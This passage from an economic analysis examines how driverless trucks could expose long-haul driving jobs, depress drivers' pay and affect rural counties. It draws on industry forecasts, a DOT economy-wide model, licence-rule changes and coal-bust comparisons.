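To convert these shares into jobs, the study used earlier counts of long-haul drivers, which ranged from 300,000 to 550,000. The results range from 30,000 jobs (10 percent of the lowest count) to just over 500,000 (94 percent of the highest). The range is wide because both the technology and the number of long-haul drivers are uncertain. If there are 425,000 drivers, the National Academies' figure, the southern scenario would expose about 42,500 jobs and the national one about 400,000.

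The southern figure may be a little low because it includes only trips that begin and end in the region. It excludes a load from Dallas to Chicago, for example, even though a driverless truck could take it across Texas and hand it over at a hub further north. It is doubtful that this would be profitable, since each extra hand-over costs money, but some carriers with long routes out of Texas might try it.

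The second scenario has the opposite problem, because it equates half a year's work with half the jobs. A carrier that can use driverless trucks in Ohio only from April to September still needs drivers for the rest of the year, and it can't easily hire hundreds of experienced people each October and let them go each spring. Some carriers might keep their drivers all year and use the trucks for extra freight in summer. Others might make long-haul driving seasonal work. Either way, more than half of the hours would be exposed to automation without half of the drivers losing their jobs.

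Trips between 150 and 500 miles contribute little to the last step because the trucks are already making them in the South all year and elsewhere in summer. That leaves mostly shorter winter trips outside the South, which add at most about 11 percentage points. Longer trips account for most of the step, partly because they involve more driving and partly because they include most of the rest time counted.

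The researchers also interviewed people in the industry to check whether a truck could do the highway part alone. None of the drivers saw a major barrier, though several mentioned bad weather, missing lane markings and the loss of a satellite signal. Drivers also said that employers usually want them to call for help with a breakdown instead of repairing the truck, which makes a driver on board less important. The researchers interviewed only five drivers, so this is weak evidence about truckers in general. Still, these drivers didn't insist that a machine couldn't do their job, even though they had an obvious reason to.

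### Whether cheaper freight would create enough local work

Developers often reply that driverless trucks will create as many driving jobs as they remove. They argue that automation makes freight cheaper, so customers ship more of it, and every additional load needs a local driver at each end. In 2018 Uber, which was then developing driverless trucks, predicted that a million self-driving trucks would shift nearly a million jobs from long-haul to local work and create about 400,000 more, according to SCDigest. *What do self-driving vehicles mean for jobs and the economy*, a piece by Theodosiou-Pisanelli for Aurora, also predicts more demand for drivers on shorter routes.

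Uber's numbers are wrong because they have a million long-haul jobs shifting to local work, when there are only 300,000 to 550,000 long-haul jobs. The general argument that long-haul jobs would shift to local work still needs a better test.

In the study's national scenario, machines take over 94 of every 100 hours that long-haul freight takes today, and people keep 6. If the amount of freight then grows by half, the human hours rise from 6 to 9, so drivers still lose 91 of the original 100. The study's own estimate of the loss after that growth is slightly lower, at 89 percent. Simple multiplication doesn't explain the two-point difference, but it matters little. On these assumptions, freight would have to grow to almost 17 times its present volume before local work replaced all the lost hours.

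That test is unfair to the developers because it counts rest and ignores work at loading docks. The 1,000-mile trip is a fairer test. The truck would take over 15.8 of its 24.4 working hours, leaving 8.6 for people, if local drivers still do all the waiting and paperwork. If changing trailers adds an hour of work at each of the two hubs, human work rises to 10.6 hours, or 43 percent of the original total. If freight also grows by half, human work rises to 65 percent of its old level.

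| Way of counting | Human work left, no growth | Human work left, freight up by half |
|---|---|---|
| Study's hours, including rest | 6% | 9% |
| All working hours on the example trip | 35% | 53% |
| The same, plus an hour at each hub | 43% | 65% |

Even the most generous version of the calculation leaves a third of the work unreplaced. Freight would have to more than double to make up the difference. The calculation uses one invented trip and an average from a 2010 survey, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. But Viscelli reached a similar proportion by another method. He expected transfer hubs to create at least 100,000 local jobs, equal to about a third of the 294,000 long-haul jobs he considered at risk.

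Growth of 50 percent would also be hard to achieve through lower prices alone. The Steer Group, a consultancy, forecast in 2026 that driverless trucks would cut the per-mile cost of operating a truck by 15 to 25 percent, according to *Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%* (Cannon, 2026). One of the higher estimates in research on freight prices implies that truck freight grows by about 1 percent for every 1 percent fall in cost, as shippers switch from rail and other transport. At that rate, a 25 percent saving would increase truck freight by about 25 percent. Trucks already carry about 70 percent of American freight by weight, and much of the rest goes by rail for reasons other than price, such as the weight of the cargo or tracks that run up to a factory.

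Freight will probably grow for other reasons too. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a fact sheet from a developer, uses a forecast that truck tonnage will rise 24 percent, from 11.27 billion tons in 2024 to 13.99 billion in 2035. Combined with a 25 percent increase from lower prices, freight would grow by about half. But without driverless trucks, the forecast growth would have created long-haul jobs, so it is misleading to credit the trucks with the local work it brings.

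The developers' case is stronger if it includes parcel deliveries to people's homes. Viscelli thinks new local driving jobs of all kinds could outnumber the long-haul jobs lost over the next few decades, and Monaco also expected more last-mile work. But much of that growth comes from online shopping and would happen even without driverless trucks. Driving a delivery van is also different work from driving a tractor-trailer, even if a national total counts both as driving jobs.

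### Newer forecasts and today's routes

In its fact sheet, Torc counts about 400,000 long-haul drivers among 3.3 million truck drivers and says automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce. Its count of exposed drivers is close to the academic estimates, but Torc and the academics disagree about what will happen to those drivers.

The Steer Group made a much more ambitious forecast in its March 2026 report, the source of the cost savings above. It projects 170,000 driverless trucks by 2035. According to Cannon, they would make up 8 percent of the trucking fleet and drive 33 billion of the more than 200 billion miles that semi-trucks cover each year. Aurora (2026), which commissioned the report, highlighted the 17,000 jobs that autonomous trucking already supports.

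Driverless trucks would make up eight percent of the fleet, and each would cover about 194,000 miles a year, nearly twice what one driver does. At 100,000 miles per driver, their 33 billion miles a year are the work of 330,000 people, more than three-quarters of the National Academies' estimate of all long-haul drivers. Some of those miles would be new freight that no driver hauls today, so fewer than 330,000 jobs would be lost. Even so, Aurora's forecast implies that machines could be doing much of today's long-haul driving within nine years.

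The forecast date is probably too early. FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds* describes the forecast as an accelerated scenario. Aurora is already behind schedule, and even if it had its planned 30,000 trucks by the end of 2030, the industry would need almost six times as many five years later to meet the forecast.

Today's routes resemble a small part of the study's southern scenario. Aurora's ten routes all lie in the Southwest, and Axios' *The link between autonomous trucks and your grocery bill*, an article promoting the company, describes a network spreading across the Sun Belt. The southern scenario would expose about 42,500 jobs, but very little of that work has gone to machines. At its mileage in the first half of 2026, Aurora's fleet was doing roughly the work of five drivers.

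In 2018, Viscelli laid out what he considered the most aggressive realistic timeline. Carriers would begin using driverless trucks on Interstate 10 in the Southwest after three to seven years, and several thousand would be on southern highways after seven to ten, or by 2028. He was right about the location, and the first launches came roughly on time. The number of trucks is well behind his timeline, since Aurora expects only a little over 1,000 by the end of 2027.

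In the study, exposed hours rise from 10 percent to more than half once driverless trucks can operate outside the South in spring and summer. Trucks that have driven only in the Sun Belt could do this without being able to handle snow, but northern states would have to allow them and companies would have to build terminals there. FreightWaves reports that the Steer forecast has a national network in place by 2030. Progress on snow would still matter, because a carrier might hesitate to invest in a northern terminal that stands idle every winter.

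## How automated work turns into lost jobs and lower pay

A carrier can buy driverless trucks without laying off drivers, because some drivers leave trucking every year and the carrier can choose not to replace them. For the next few years, the people most likely to lose out are working drivers whose pay rises by less than it would have and people who would otherwise have become truckers. Large layoffs would happen only if driverless trucks spread faster than drivers leave.

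### What a carrier does when it needs fewer drivers

In a made-up example, a truckload carrier with 1,000 long-haul drivers adds 25 driverless trucks, each doing the work of two drivers. If its freight doesn't grow, it needs 50 fewer drivers.

The easiest response is to hire 50 fewer people that year. If the carrier had idle trucks because it couldn't find drivers, it can leave those vacancies unfilled, and nobody loses a job. But it then has less reason to raise pay, so its existing drivers may miss out on a rise.

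The carrier could also move people to local runs between transfer hubs and customers, or keep everyone and share out the remaining miles. If it shared out the miles, each of the 1,000 drivers would get about 5 percent fewer. A driver who is paid by the mile and earns $68,000 a year would lose $3,400, and that loss wouldn't appear in any count of lost jobs. Owner-operators have even less protection, because the carrier can offer them fewer loads.

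Dismissal is usually the last choice. A carrier that lets experienced drivers go has to pay to recruit others when freight picks up.

### Changing employers and leaving trucking

Truck drivers change employers often. *Trucking By the Numbers* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that carrier turnover, the share of a company's drivers who leave it in a year, averages 44.2 percent at for-hire carriers and 17.1 percent at private fleets. A speaker in a trade magazine interview, CCJ's *How DOT's non-citizen CDL crackdown could affect driver recruiting*, says turnover exceeds 100 percent at some carriers. That can happen when a company fills the same jobs more than once in a year.

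Many of these drivers go straight to another trucking company, so turnover greatly overstates how fast the workforce would shrink if hiring stopped. The relevant figure is occupational exit, the share of drivers who retire or change trades each year. Groshen et al. put it at 10.5 percent, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics projections, and *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (Waschik, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rate. This figure covers heavy-truck drivers in general, so the rate for long-haul drivers could be higher or lower.

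At average for-hire turnover, a carrier with 1,000 drivers loses 442 a year. If 105 of them leave trucking, the other 337 will soon look for work at other carriers. One carrier acting alone could therefore shrink by hundreds of drivers in a year without dismissing anyone. If every carrier did the same, those 337 would find nobody hiring. The industry as a whole could therefore automate only 105 jobs per 1,000 drivers each year without leaving drivers who want to stay in trucking out of work.

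### When layoffs begin

The number of layoffs in a year is the fall in jobs minus the number of drivers who leave the occupation. If more drivers leave than jobs disappear, there are no layoffs and carriers still hire.

Take a workforce of 400,000 long-haul drivers, of whom 8 percent leave trucking each year. (Both are round numbers for illustration.)

| Fall in jobs | Jobs lost | Drivers who leave | Result |
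|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 32,000 | 12,000 new hires |
| 15% | 60,000 | 32,000 | 28,000 layoffs |

The 1,000 trucks Aurora plans to have at the end of 2027 would do the work of about 2,000 drivers. That is far too few to cause layoffs, because in the example that many drivers leave the trade every three or four weeks.

Aurora's plan for 2030 would come much closer to the limit. To get from 1,000 trucks to 30,000 in three years, the fleet might grow to 3,000 by the end of 2028 and 10,000 by the end of 2029. It would take over the work of 4,000 more drivers in 2028, 14,000 in 2029 and 40,000 in 2030. Normal departures would easily cover the job losses in the first two years. In 2030, only about 30,000 drivers would leave, so almost 10,000 would be laid off. But if the exit rate were 10.5 percent instead of 8, departures would cover nearly all of that year's losses too.

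A small change in the exit rate therefore determines whether carriers lay off any drivers, and the rate will probably change. New recruits probably quit trucking more often than experienced drivers, so the rate should fall once carriers stop recruiting. Drivers may also stay if other work is scarce. But some older drivers may retire early rather than accept fewer miles or a local route.

The rule also counts every departure as voluntary, whether a driver retires happily at 67 or quits because the good runs have gone. Drivers can therefore have a bad year even when no one is laid off.

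### The Transportation Department's forecast

Waschik and colleagues used the same reasoning in a model of the whole American economy, in which each industry chooses the cheapest mix of workers and equipment, households spend what they earn, and prices adjust until supply matches demand. They ran the model with and without driverless trucks and took the difference as the effect of automation. They assumed that a driverless truck would use about 5 percent less fuel than one with a driver, run for more hours, and cost $100,000 more at first, with the difference later falling to $50,000.

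They tested three speeds of adoption. Ten years after coming to market, driverless trucks make up 19 percent of new purchases in the slow case, 48 percent in the medium case and 75 percent in the fast one. The fleet changes more slowly because a long-haul truck lasts about nine years. In the fast case, about 41 percent of long-haul trucks are driverless after ten years.

The researchers calculated the number of new hires by adding the year's change in jobs to the number of drivers who had left. A negative result means layoffs. In the first year without automation, 10,343 new jobs and 58,698 departures gave 69,041 hires.

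By the thirtieth year, employment at for-hire trucking companies is 20 to 25 percent lower than it would have been without driverless trucks. In private fleets, which do less long-haul work, it is 4 to 5 percent lower. But the slow and medium cases involve no layoffs. In the fast case, layoffs last for five years and peak in the eleventh year at about 11,000, or 1.7 percent of the long-haul drivers there would have been without automation.

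The forecast for hiring is much worse. By the thirtieth year, carriers would hire about 110,000 long-haul drivers a year without automation, but about 23,000 in the fast case. At the study's rates of exit and growth, the lower figure implies a workforce of roughly 185,000 long-haul drivers, compared with 559,000 at the start. Two-thirds of the jobs would disappear with few layoffs, and most of the loss would fall on people who would otherwise have become long-haul drivers.

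Other workers gain from cheaper freight and more investment, which raise average earnings across the economy by $203 a year in the slow case and $267 in the fast one. Total employment is higher by an average of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs. But the model has a single labour market with no separate wage for drivers, so it can't show drivers' pay falling while other workers' pay rises.

#### How far to trust it

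Waschik and colleagues assume that truck mileage rises by about 1.8 percent a year and that, without automation, the number of drivers rises with it. That looks optimistic, since employment in long-distance trucking is still well below its pre-pandemic level. But the growth rate has little effect on the layoff estimates. When they halved it, peak layoffs in the fast case rose only from 11,300 to 12,300.

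The exit rate matters more, and they report no test of it. By the eleventh year of the fast case, perhaps 350,000 long-haul drivers would remain. If 8 percent of them left the trade that year instead of 10.5 percent, nearly 9,000 fewer would leave, and layoffs would reach about 20,000. This rough calculation suggests that the published peak could easily be too low by half.

The study also leaves out owner-operators, because the researchers couldn't identify them in the industry data. But it allows for no new local driving jobs at transfer hubs either, which could offset some of the losses. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking*, a later set of slides on the same work, acknowledges that the study's picture of the technology and the industry is now five or six years old.

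Waschik and colleagues call the fast case "very optimistic", but some developers expect even faster change. In the Steer Group forecast that Aurora commissioned, by 2035, ten years after the first launch, driverless trucks cover as many miles as 330,000 drivers. In the study's fast case, they replace about 275,000 drivers in the same time. Some of Steer's miles would carry new freight, so the two estimates are fairly close. If Steer's forecast is right, even the study's own method implies some layoffs.

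Meera Joshi, then FMCSA's acting head, was more concerned than the researchers. She expected automation to have "extremely real and broad impacts" on the workforce, according to FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks*. Her view is compatible with a forecast of few layoffs, since hiring and pay can change a great deal without them.

### Whether long-haul drivers can move to local work

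Waschik and colleagues conclude that layoffs "should not be a significant concern" because long-haul drivers can switch to short-haul jobs. They estimate 11,000 layoffs in the worst year of the fast case, while about 134,000 short-haul drivers leave the trade each year. On numbers alone, those departures would open more than enough jobs for the laid-off drivers.

But carriers already fill those openings with other people. If a former long-haul driver takes a local job, a would-be recruit doesn't get it. A large group of experienced applicants could also hold down pay for local jobs.

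A 2024 American Trucking Associations survey of 120 fleets with more than 150,000 employee drivers gives some idea of how the move would affect a driver's income. Heavy Duty Trucking reported these medians for 2023.

| Type of work | Median pay |
|---|---|
| Truckload | $76,420 |
| Less-than-truckload, between terminals | $94,525 |
| Less-than-truckload, local | $80,680 |
| Private fleets | $95,114 |

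A truckload driver who moved to a local less-than-truckload job would earn about $4,300 more and probably sleep at home. A driver on runs between terminals would lose almost $14,000, or 15 percent. That loss is more than 50 times the average yearly gain to other workers in the study's fast case.

The comparison makes the move look too favourable in one respect, because better-paid local jobs are hard to get. If they were easy to get, many truckload drivers would already have taken them. Less-than-truckload carriers have limited openings, near their own terminals, and can be selective. Much other local work, such as hauling gravel or delivering to shops, may pay less. The survey also leans towards large employers, since its medians are far above the $59,710 that the average heavy-truck driver earned in 2025. But annual pay doesn't account for the long hours of long-haul work, so a driver who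 takes a lower salary might still earn more per hour.

Economists who study mass layoffs have generally found that long-serving workers earn less for years afterwards, partly because they lose seniority and skills that only their old employer valued. Truckload drivers who change companies every year or two have little seniority to lose, and their licence is valid everywhere. Drivers with 20 years at a less-than-truckload company have much more to lose. It is therefore reasonable to expect many truckload drivers to move to local work, but not the best-paid long-haul drivers.

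### How pay can fall while drivers keep their jobs

Driverless trucks can also reduce pay by lowering the price of freight. ATRI found that driver wages cost carriers 81.8 cents a mile in 2025 and benefits another 21 cents, according to Truckers News' *Driver pay doesn't keep up with inflation; benefits are a leading cost* (2026). The total, about $1.03, is 18 cents more than the 85 cents a mile that Aurora wants to charge for its software. If driverless carriers passed all of that saving on to customers, an ordinary carrier that matched their price by cutting wages alone would have to lower them to about 64 cents a mile, a 22 percent cut. A driver who covers 100,000 miles a year would lose almost $18,000 a year.

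Driverless trucks would push down drivers' pay on a route only once there were many of them. While a route has only a few, human drivers still carry most of the freight and their costs set the price. A driverless carrier can charge nearly the same and keep the difference. It has a reason to undercut them only once it has more trucks than it can fill at that price. Pay is therefore likely to hold up at first and then come under pressure quite suddenly, route by route.

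Drivers could also lose income even if their rate per mile stayed the same. Developers want to automate long, simple routes, where drivers cover the most miles. The remaining loads would involve shorter trips and more waiting at docks. A driver who went from 2,000 miles a week to 1,800 would lose about $160 a week at the 2025 average wage.

Owner-operators would be the most exposed to lower freight rates because they have no employer to absorb the loss. Clients of ATBS, a business-services firm for independent drivers, earned an average of $71,800 in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to FreightWaves' *ATBS* (2026). If rates fell by 10 cents a mile, someone who drives 100,000 miles a year would lose $10,000, or 14 percent of that income. Many would probably keep driving because they'd still have a truck to pay for.

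### The dispute over a driver shortage

Developers often argue that their trucks will do driving jobs that nobody wants. For example, Torc's *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) cites two American Trucking Associations reports on a driver shortage. Industry estimates put the shortage at 60,000 to 80,000 drivers, according to an advocacy group cited by Heavy Duty Trucking. If that is right, 30,000 to 40,000 driverless trucks could go into service before they took work from anyone.

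Critics, including the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, reply that carriers have trouble keeping drivers, not finding them. A company that can't find workers would normally raise pay until it could. Yet only 42 percent of truckload carriers in the 2024 survey had raised wages, according to Transport Topics' *ATA Begins Surveying for 2026 Driver Compensation Study* (2026). Private fleets pay about a quarter more than truckload carriers and have much lower turnover, although they may also get drivers home more often.

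High turnover also explains why a shortage seems real to carriers. The company with 1,000 drivers has to find 442 recruits a year just to stay the same size, so its recruiters are always short of people, even if the industry has enough licensed drivers. Carriers fairly point out that a truckload company that raises wages alone may lose customers to a cheaper one. But that is a reason the industry won't pay enough to keep drivers, not evidence that there are too few of them.

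The freight market of 2023 to 2025 is also evidence against a lasting driver shortage. According to Phenomenal World, carriers turned down fewer than 5 percent of the loads shippers offered them, so trucks and drivers were easy to find. By February 2026 they were turning down 14.3 percent. Drivers now seem scarce, but the scarcity is recent and results at least partly from government policy.

Whichever side is right, filling vacancies with driverless trucks weakens drivers' bargaining power. Without the trucks, some carriers would have to offer higher wages or better schedules to fill those jobs.

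### The licence and English-language rules

One of two federal measures removing drivers from the industry restricts the non-domiciled licences that states issue to foreign nationals. FMCSA issued an emergency rule in September 2025, but a federal appeals court in Washington suspended it, according to The Loadstar's *Forget Amazon*. The agency finalised the rule in February 2026. Since March 16, states have been able to issue or renew these licences only for people with certain employment-based visas, according to a later update to J.B. Hunt's *Immigration Policy and Enforcement Impact on U.S. Commercial Driver Supply* (2025). That excludes most refugees, people with asylum and others whose permission to work doesn't come from an employment-based visa.

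The roughly 194,000 licence holders whom FMCSA expects to fail the new test won't all lose their licences at once, because the rule affects current drivers when they renew, according to Trucking Dive. But some have already lost them for other reasons. Rahman (2026) reports in *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers* that federal audits found states issuing licences that outlasted the driver's permission to work, and that by May 2026 officials had prompted states to revoke more than 28,000. California alone cancelled 13,000 in March.

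The other measure enforces an old requirement that truckers speak and read enough English to talk to officials, understand road signs and complete reports. Under an executive order of April 2025, inspectors can order drivers who don't meet the requirement off the road. In designated zones along the Mexican border, inspectors can cite these drivers but don't order them off the road. In the first wave of one enforcement campaign, inspectors carried out 8,215 inspections and took nearly 500 drivers off the road over their English, according to FMCSA's *Securing Our Roads* (2026).

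J.B. Hunt's estimate that 214,000 to 437,000 licence holders would be lost over two or three years covers both the licence rule and the English checks. The lower figure is the sum of the 194,000 people the licence rule would exclude and the roughly 20,000 a year that English checks were removing. The higher figure would require far more people to fail the English test. A study for J.B. Hunt estimated that almost 5 percent of all drivers, or 197,000, might fail, but called this the most uncertain part of its forecast because officials had no standard test of fluency.

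There are good reasons to doubt the higher figure. An order to stop driving doesn't take away a driver's licence. The Journal of Commerce (2026) quotes a former trucking company owner who said drivers often wait for the officer to leave and then carry on. Many licence holders also don't drive for a living.

The courts could still reduce the effect. In September 2026, judges in Washington questioned whether the government had justified the licence rule on safety grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*. In November, another appeals court stopped the government from withholding more than $73 million in highway money from New York over its licences, finding that the state had broken no requirement in force at the time. That ruling left the newer limits on eligibility in place.

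Recruits may also become scarcer. By December 2025, FMCSA had removed nearly 3,000 of 16,000 training providers from its approved list and warned another 4,500. Some of these providers may have trained few or no drivers, so the number of new truckers won't necessarily fall by the same share.

### How a tight market hides the loss

The effect on freight prices took time to appear. In December 2025, an analyst at the freight-data company DAT said that enforcement of English proficiency requirements had "absolutely not" affected rates, according to Overdrive's *10,000 CDL drivers out-of-service with English language proficiency violations*. But between July and October 2026, trucking companies' prices rose by about 10 percent, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. In *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different*, Lockridge (2026) reported that demand for freight was still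 sluggish and attributed the tighter market to higher costs and tougher enforcement.

Many carriers raised drivers' pay in 2026, and at least two did so twice, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Nussbaum, Roehl Announce Second Driver Pay Increase This Year* (2026). Lockridge (2026) found in *Why Hiring Truck Drivers Is Getting Harder* that carriers were also spending more to recruit.

The effects of driverless trucks are unlikely to be noticeable amid changes of this size. Even J.B. Hunt's lower estimate, spread over three years, comes to about 71,000 licence holders a year, while Aurora's first 1,000 trucks would replace 2,000 drivers. Pay could therefore keep rising while driverless trucks took over more highway runs, and a driver looking at job advertisements would see no sign of a threat.

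High wages also make driverless trucks a better investment. A carrier that buys them in 2027 because it can't find drivers will still own them if freight slumps in 2029. It might then keep the driverless trucks running and park the ones that need a driver, since parking those saves wages. The job losses would appear during the slump, and drivers might blame the economy for them. This is a guess about how carriers would behave, based on the fact that a carrier can stop paying a driver more easily than it can stop paying for a truck.

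### No measured effect in Texas yet

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how driverless trucks have affected drivers' jobs or pay in Texas. Any effect would be very hard to detect. In the first half of 2026, Aurora's fleet did roughly the work of five drivers, and most of its trucks still carried an observer. A carrier with 1,000 drivers and average turnover loses more than five drivers a week. Even 200 trucks, Aurora's target for February 2027, would do the work of only about 400 drivers.

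A researcher could later compare pay on the driverless routes with pay on similar routes elsewhere. The licence rules would complicate the comparison, because J.B. Hunt expects them to have large effects in California, New Jersey, New York and Florida. If the loss of immigrant drivers raised pay faster in those states than in Texas, the researcher could wrongly blame driverless trucks for the slower growth in Texas.

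State averages could also miss the drivers who lose work first. A truckload driver who no longer gets loads from Dallas to Houston can haul one to Oklahoma instead, so the loss is small and spread over many drivers. But a less-than-truckload driver may make the same run between two terminals every night. If a driverless truck takes over that run, the driver will have to find another run, even if trucking pay in Texas is still rising.

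## Where the losses fall in rural regions

Rural areas would probably lose more than their share of jobs to driverless trucks, because many long-haul drivers live there and few other local jobs pay as well. No study has yet measured a rural loss, and even if the national loss were large, each county might lose only a few dozen jobs.

Driverless trucks would affect the towns where drivers live and spend their pay, the truck stops where they sleep and eat, and the areas around the new transfer hubs. These places are often hundreds of miles apart, so new jobs at a hub may not help a driver's home town.

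### Where drivers live

About two in five truckers aged 55 and over lived in rural areas in 2017, but fewer than one in five of those under 35 did, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of Truckers at All-Time High* (2019). Roughly one American in five lives in a rural area, so the younger truckers were no more likely to live in one than Americans overall. Many of the older truckers have retired since then. The figures also include delivery drivers, who probably live closer to cities than long-haul drivers do.

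Truckers from small towns tend to be older, so if carriers shrink by not replacing drivers who retire, the retirees will often be from small towns. The recruits who would have replaced them might well have lived in suburbs. Small towns would therefore have lost some of this trucking income over the next decade even without automation.

No official table seems to give long-haul driving's share of rural employment, but it can be roughly estimated. The USDA's Economic Research Service counted 23.6 million jobs in nonmetropolitan counties in 2019 and 178 million in metropolitan ones. If a quarter of the 425,000 long-haul drivers live in nonmetropolitan counties, long-haul driving would account for 0.45 percent of jobs there and 0.18 percent elsewhere. (This share is a guess based on the Census figures, which define "rural" differently.) Rural areas would be two and a half times as dependent on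 long-haul driving, but it would still be a very small part of their economy.

Some places depend on trucking much more than that. These are some of the highest shares of jobs held by heavy-truck drivers of all kinds in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Place | Heavy-truck drivers | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Western North Dakota, outside metropolitan areas | 4,800 | 4.2% |
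| West Texas, outside metropolitan areas | 6,810 | 3.5% |
| Northeastern Wisconsin, outside metropolitan areas | 6,290 | 3.2% |
| Arkansas | 34,460 | 2.7% |
| North Dakota | 11,170 | 2.7% |
| Nebraska | 24,720 | 2.5% |
| Iowa | 37,530 | 2.4% |
| Wyoming | 6,250 | 2.3% |
| **United States** | **2,044,400** | **1.3%** |

These figures don't reliably show where drivers live. The bureau collects them from employers, as Wang, Mack and colleagues point out in *Assessing Alternative Occupations for Truck Drivers*, so they show where people work. For example, a J.B. Hunt driver who lives in rural Mississippi might count as an Arkansas worker because the company has its headquarters in north-west Arkansas. Heavy-truck drivers hold 4.3 percent of jobs in the metropolitan area around that headquarters.

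The figures also leave out the self-employed and include local drivers, who outnumber long-haul drivers nationally. A region can depend heavily on trucks but have few long-haul jobs to lose. Western North Dakota and West Texas, for example, produce oil, so many of their drivers probably haul water, sand and crude over short distances.

### How a long-haul wage supports a small town

A long-haul driver's wage brings money into a small town, much as exports do. A driver who lives there and hauls televisions from Los Angeles to Atlanta earns money from outside the town and spends much of it locally. The town's barber earns money from neighbours and so depends on their income. If the barber's shop closes, the neighbours can spend the same money at another barber, but if the driver loses the job, less money comes into the town and the barber loses business too.

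Most small towns have only a few sources of outside income, such as a food plant, farms, pensions or government payments. Trucking is unusual among these because the employer can be anywhere. A driver can live in a town with cheap houses, 200 miles from the company's office, and needs only somewhere to park the truck.

Drivers spend some of their pay outside their home town, since a driver who is away five nights a week buys a lot of meals at truck stops. Owner-operators may also buy tyres, repairs and insurance near home, so a town would probably lose more business if an owner-operator stopped driving than if an employee did.

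### A county with 160 long-haul drivers

An imaginary county has 8,000 workers, 160 of them long-haul drivers. If driverless trucks take over 60 percent of the drivers' work and jobs fall in proportion, the county loses 96 driving jobs. At the mean wage for heavy-truck drivers, those jobs paid about $5.7 million a year. If each lost driving job eliminates another 0.35 jobs in shops and other local businesses, 34 more disappear. The total loss is about 130 jobs, or 1.6 percent of the county's employment.

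Long-haul drivers are 2 percent of this county's workers, more than four times the rural average in the rough calculation above. An average rural county of the same size would have about 36 long-haul drivers and lose about 29 jobs, or 0.4 percent of all its jobs.

The loss could also be slow. If carriers stopped hiring and 10.5 percent of drivers left trucking each year, the county would take about eight years to lose the 96 driving jobs, without any layoffs. Including jobs at the local businesses, it would lose about 16 of its 8,000 jobs a year. Few residents would notice, and those who did might blame a new supermarket or a bad harvest.

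The county could lose more than 60 percent of its driving jobs. The work left for people includes local runs from transfer hubs, and a driver who lives 150 miles from the nearest hub can't do those runs and sleep at home. If all 160 drivers lost their jobs or moved away, the county would lose 216 jobs in total, or 2.7 percent of its employment.

### What happened when coal jobs disappeared

The figure of 0.35 comes from *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2004), a study of Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, where coal mining grew quickly in the 1970s and shrank in the 1980s. It compared 32 counties that got at least a tenth of their earnings from coal in 1969 with 139 counties of similar size that had no coal.

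During the bust, total employment grew 2.7 percentage points a year more slowly in the coal counties. For each mining job lost, the county lost another 0.349 jobs in businesses that serve local customers. The researchers found no clear effect on businesses that sell to the rest of the country. The two groups of counties had grown at similar rates between 1978 and 1982, when the price of coal was steady, which makes it more likely that coal caused the later difference.

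Each mining job lost in the bust eliminated more local jobs than the 0.174 that each new mining job had created in the boom. Black and colleagues suggest that migration may explain the difference, because the bust changed the population of the coal counties much more than the boom had. Families who move away no longer spend their money locally.

Newer research suggests a higher rate. In *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures*, Nason, Scavette and Stephens (2026) studied 120 Appalachian counties between 2001 and 2021. In 81 of them, the number of active mines fell between 2011 and 2016, after cheap natural gas reduced demand for coal. The median county of these 81 lost 97 mining jobs, close to the 96 driving jobs in the example. For each coal job lost, the counties had lost 0.6 other jobs after five years and 1 after ten.

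| Source of the rate | Other jobs lost per driving job | Total lost in the example county | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s coal bust | 0.35 | 130 | 1.6% |
| 2010s mine closures, after five years | 0.6 | 154 | 1.9% |
| 2010s mine closures, after ten years | 1 | 192 | 2.4% |

In 2016, wages and salaries in the counties with mine closures were 8 percent lower than in the other counties, and by 2021 they were 10 percent lower. The unemployment gap narrowed over the same period, but only because people stopped looking for work. An official watching a trucking county's unemployment rate could miss a loss for the same reason.

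#### Why trucking might do less damage

One reason to expect a smaller effect from trucking is that truckers' pay is closer to that of other workers. Nason and colleagues think the newer rate is higher partly because coal jobs had come to pay so much more than other local work. Miners earned 53 percent more than other workers in coal counties in 1986 and 102 percent more in 2011. The median heavy-truck driver earns only about 15 percent more per hour than the median American worker. The gap is probably wider in rural areas, where other jobs pay less, but it is unlikely to be near 100 percent.

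In the University of Michigan's *New U-M study assesses the impact of automation on long-haul trucking*, Parth Vaishnav, who worked on the study of operator-hours, describes long-haul jobs as "fleeting, poorly paid, and unpleasant" for most people who do them. That description is too sweeping for drivers at less-than-truckload carriers and private fleets, but a town loses less when a badly paid job disappears.

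A mine also buys services from nearby businesses, and Nason and colleagues found some of the largest job losses outside mining in transport, business support and finance. A trucking company 300 miles away buys little in its drivers' home towns. Coal also provided a far larger share of earnings in the older study's counties, a median of 25 percent, so laid-off miners competed with many others for local work.

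Other differences could make the losses in trucking worse. Nason and colleagues suggest that people left quickly in the 2010s because they no longer expected coal to recover. Few people would expect long-haul jobs to come back once machines did them. On balance, the 1980s rate looks like the better guide, though even that may be a little high.

#### Factory towns

Factory workers are closer to truckers in pay than miners are. According to Nason and colleagues, workers who faced competition from Chinese imports had already seen their pay advantage shrink, unlike miners. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the local labour markets hit hardest by those imports was still depressed almost a decade after the rise in imports levelled off, so people neither moved away nor found other work fast enough for employment to recover.

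Research cited by the Federal Reserve (2024) found that factory job losses in the mid-1990s and 2000s were more severe in remote, sparsely populated counties with less educated residents. These counties had fewer chances to develop other industries than the denser areas that lost factories in earlier decades. Long-haul drivers in similar counties would face the same lack of alternatives.

But a factory can lay off hundreds of people in one town on the same day. The 160 drivers in the example might work for 40 carriers, which would automate at different times. Cheap imports also took customers from other local factories, whereas cheap freight would help those factories sell more. Trucking losses would probably be slower and more scattered, which makes them easier for a county to absorb and for politicians to ignore.

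### What else drivers could do

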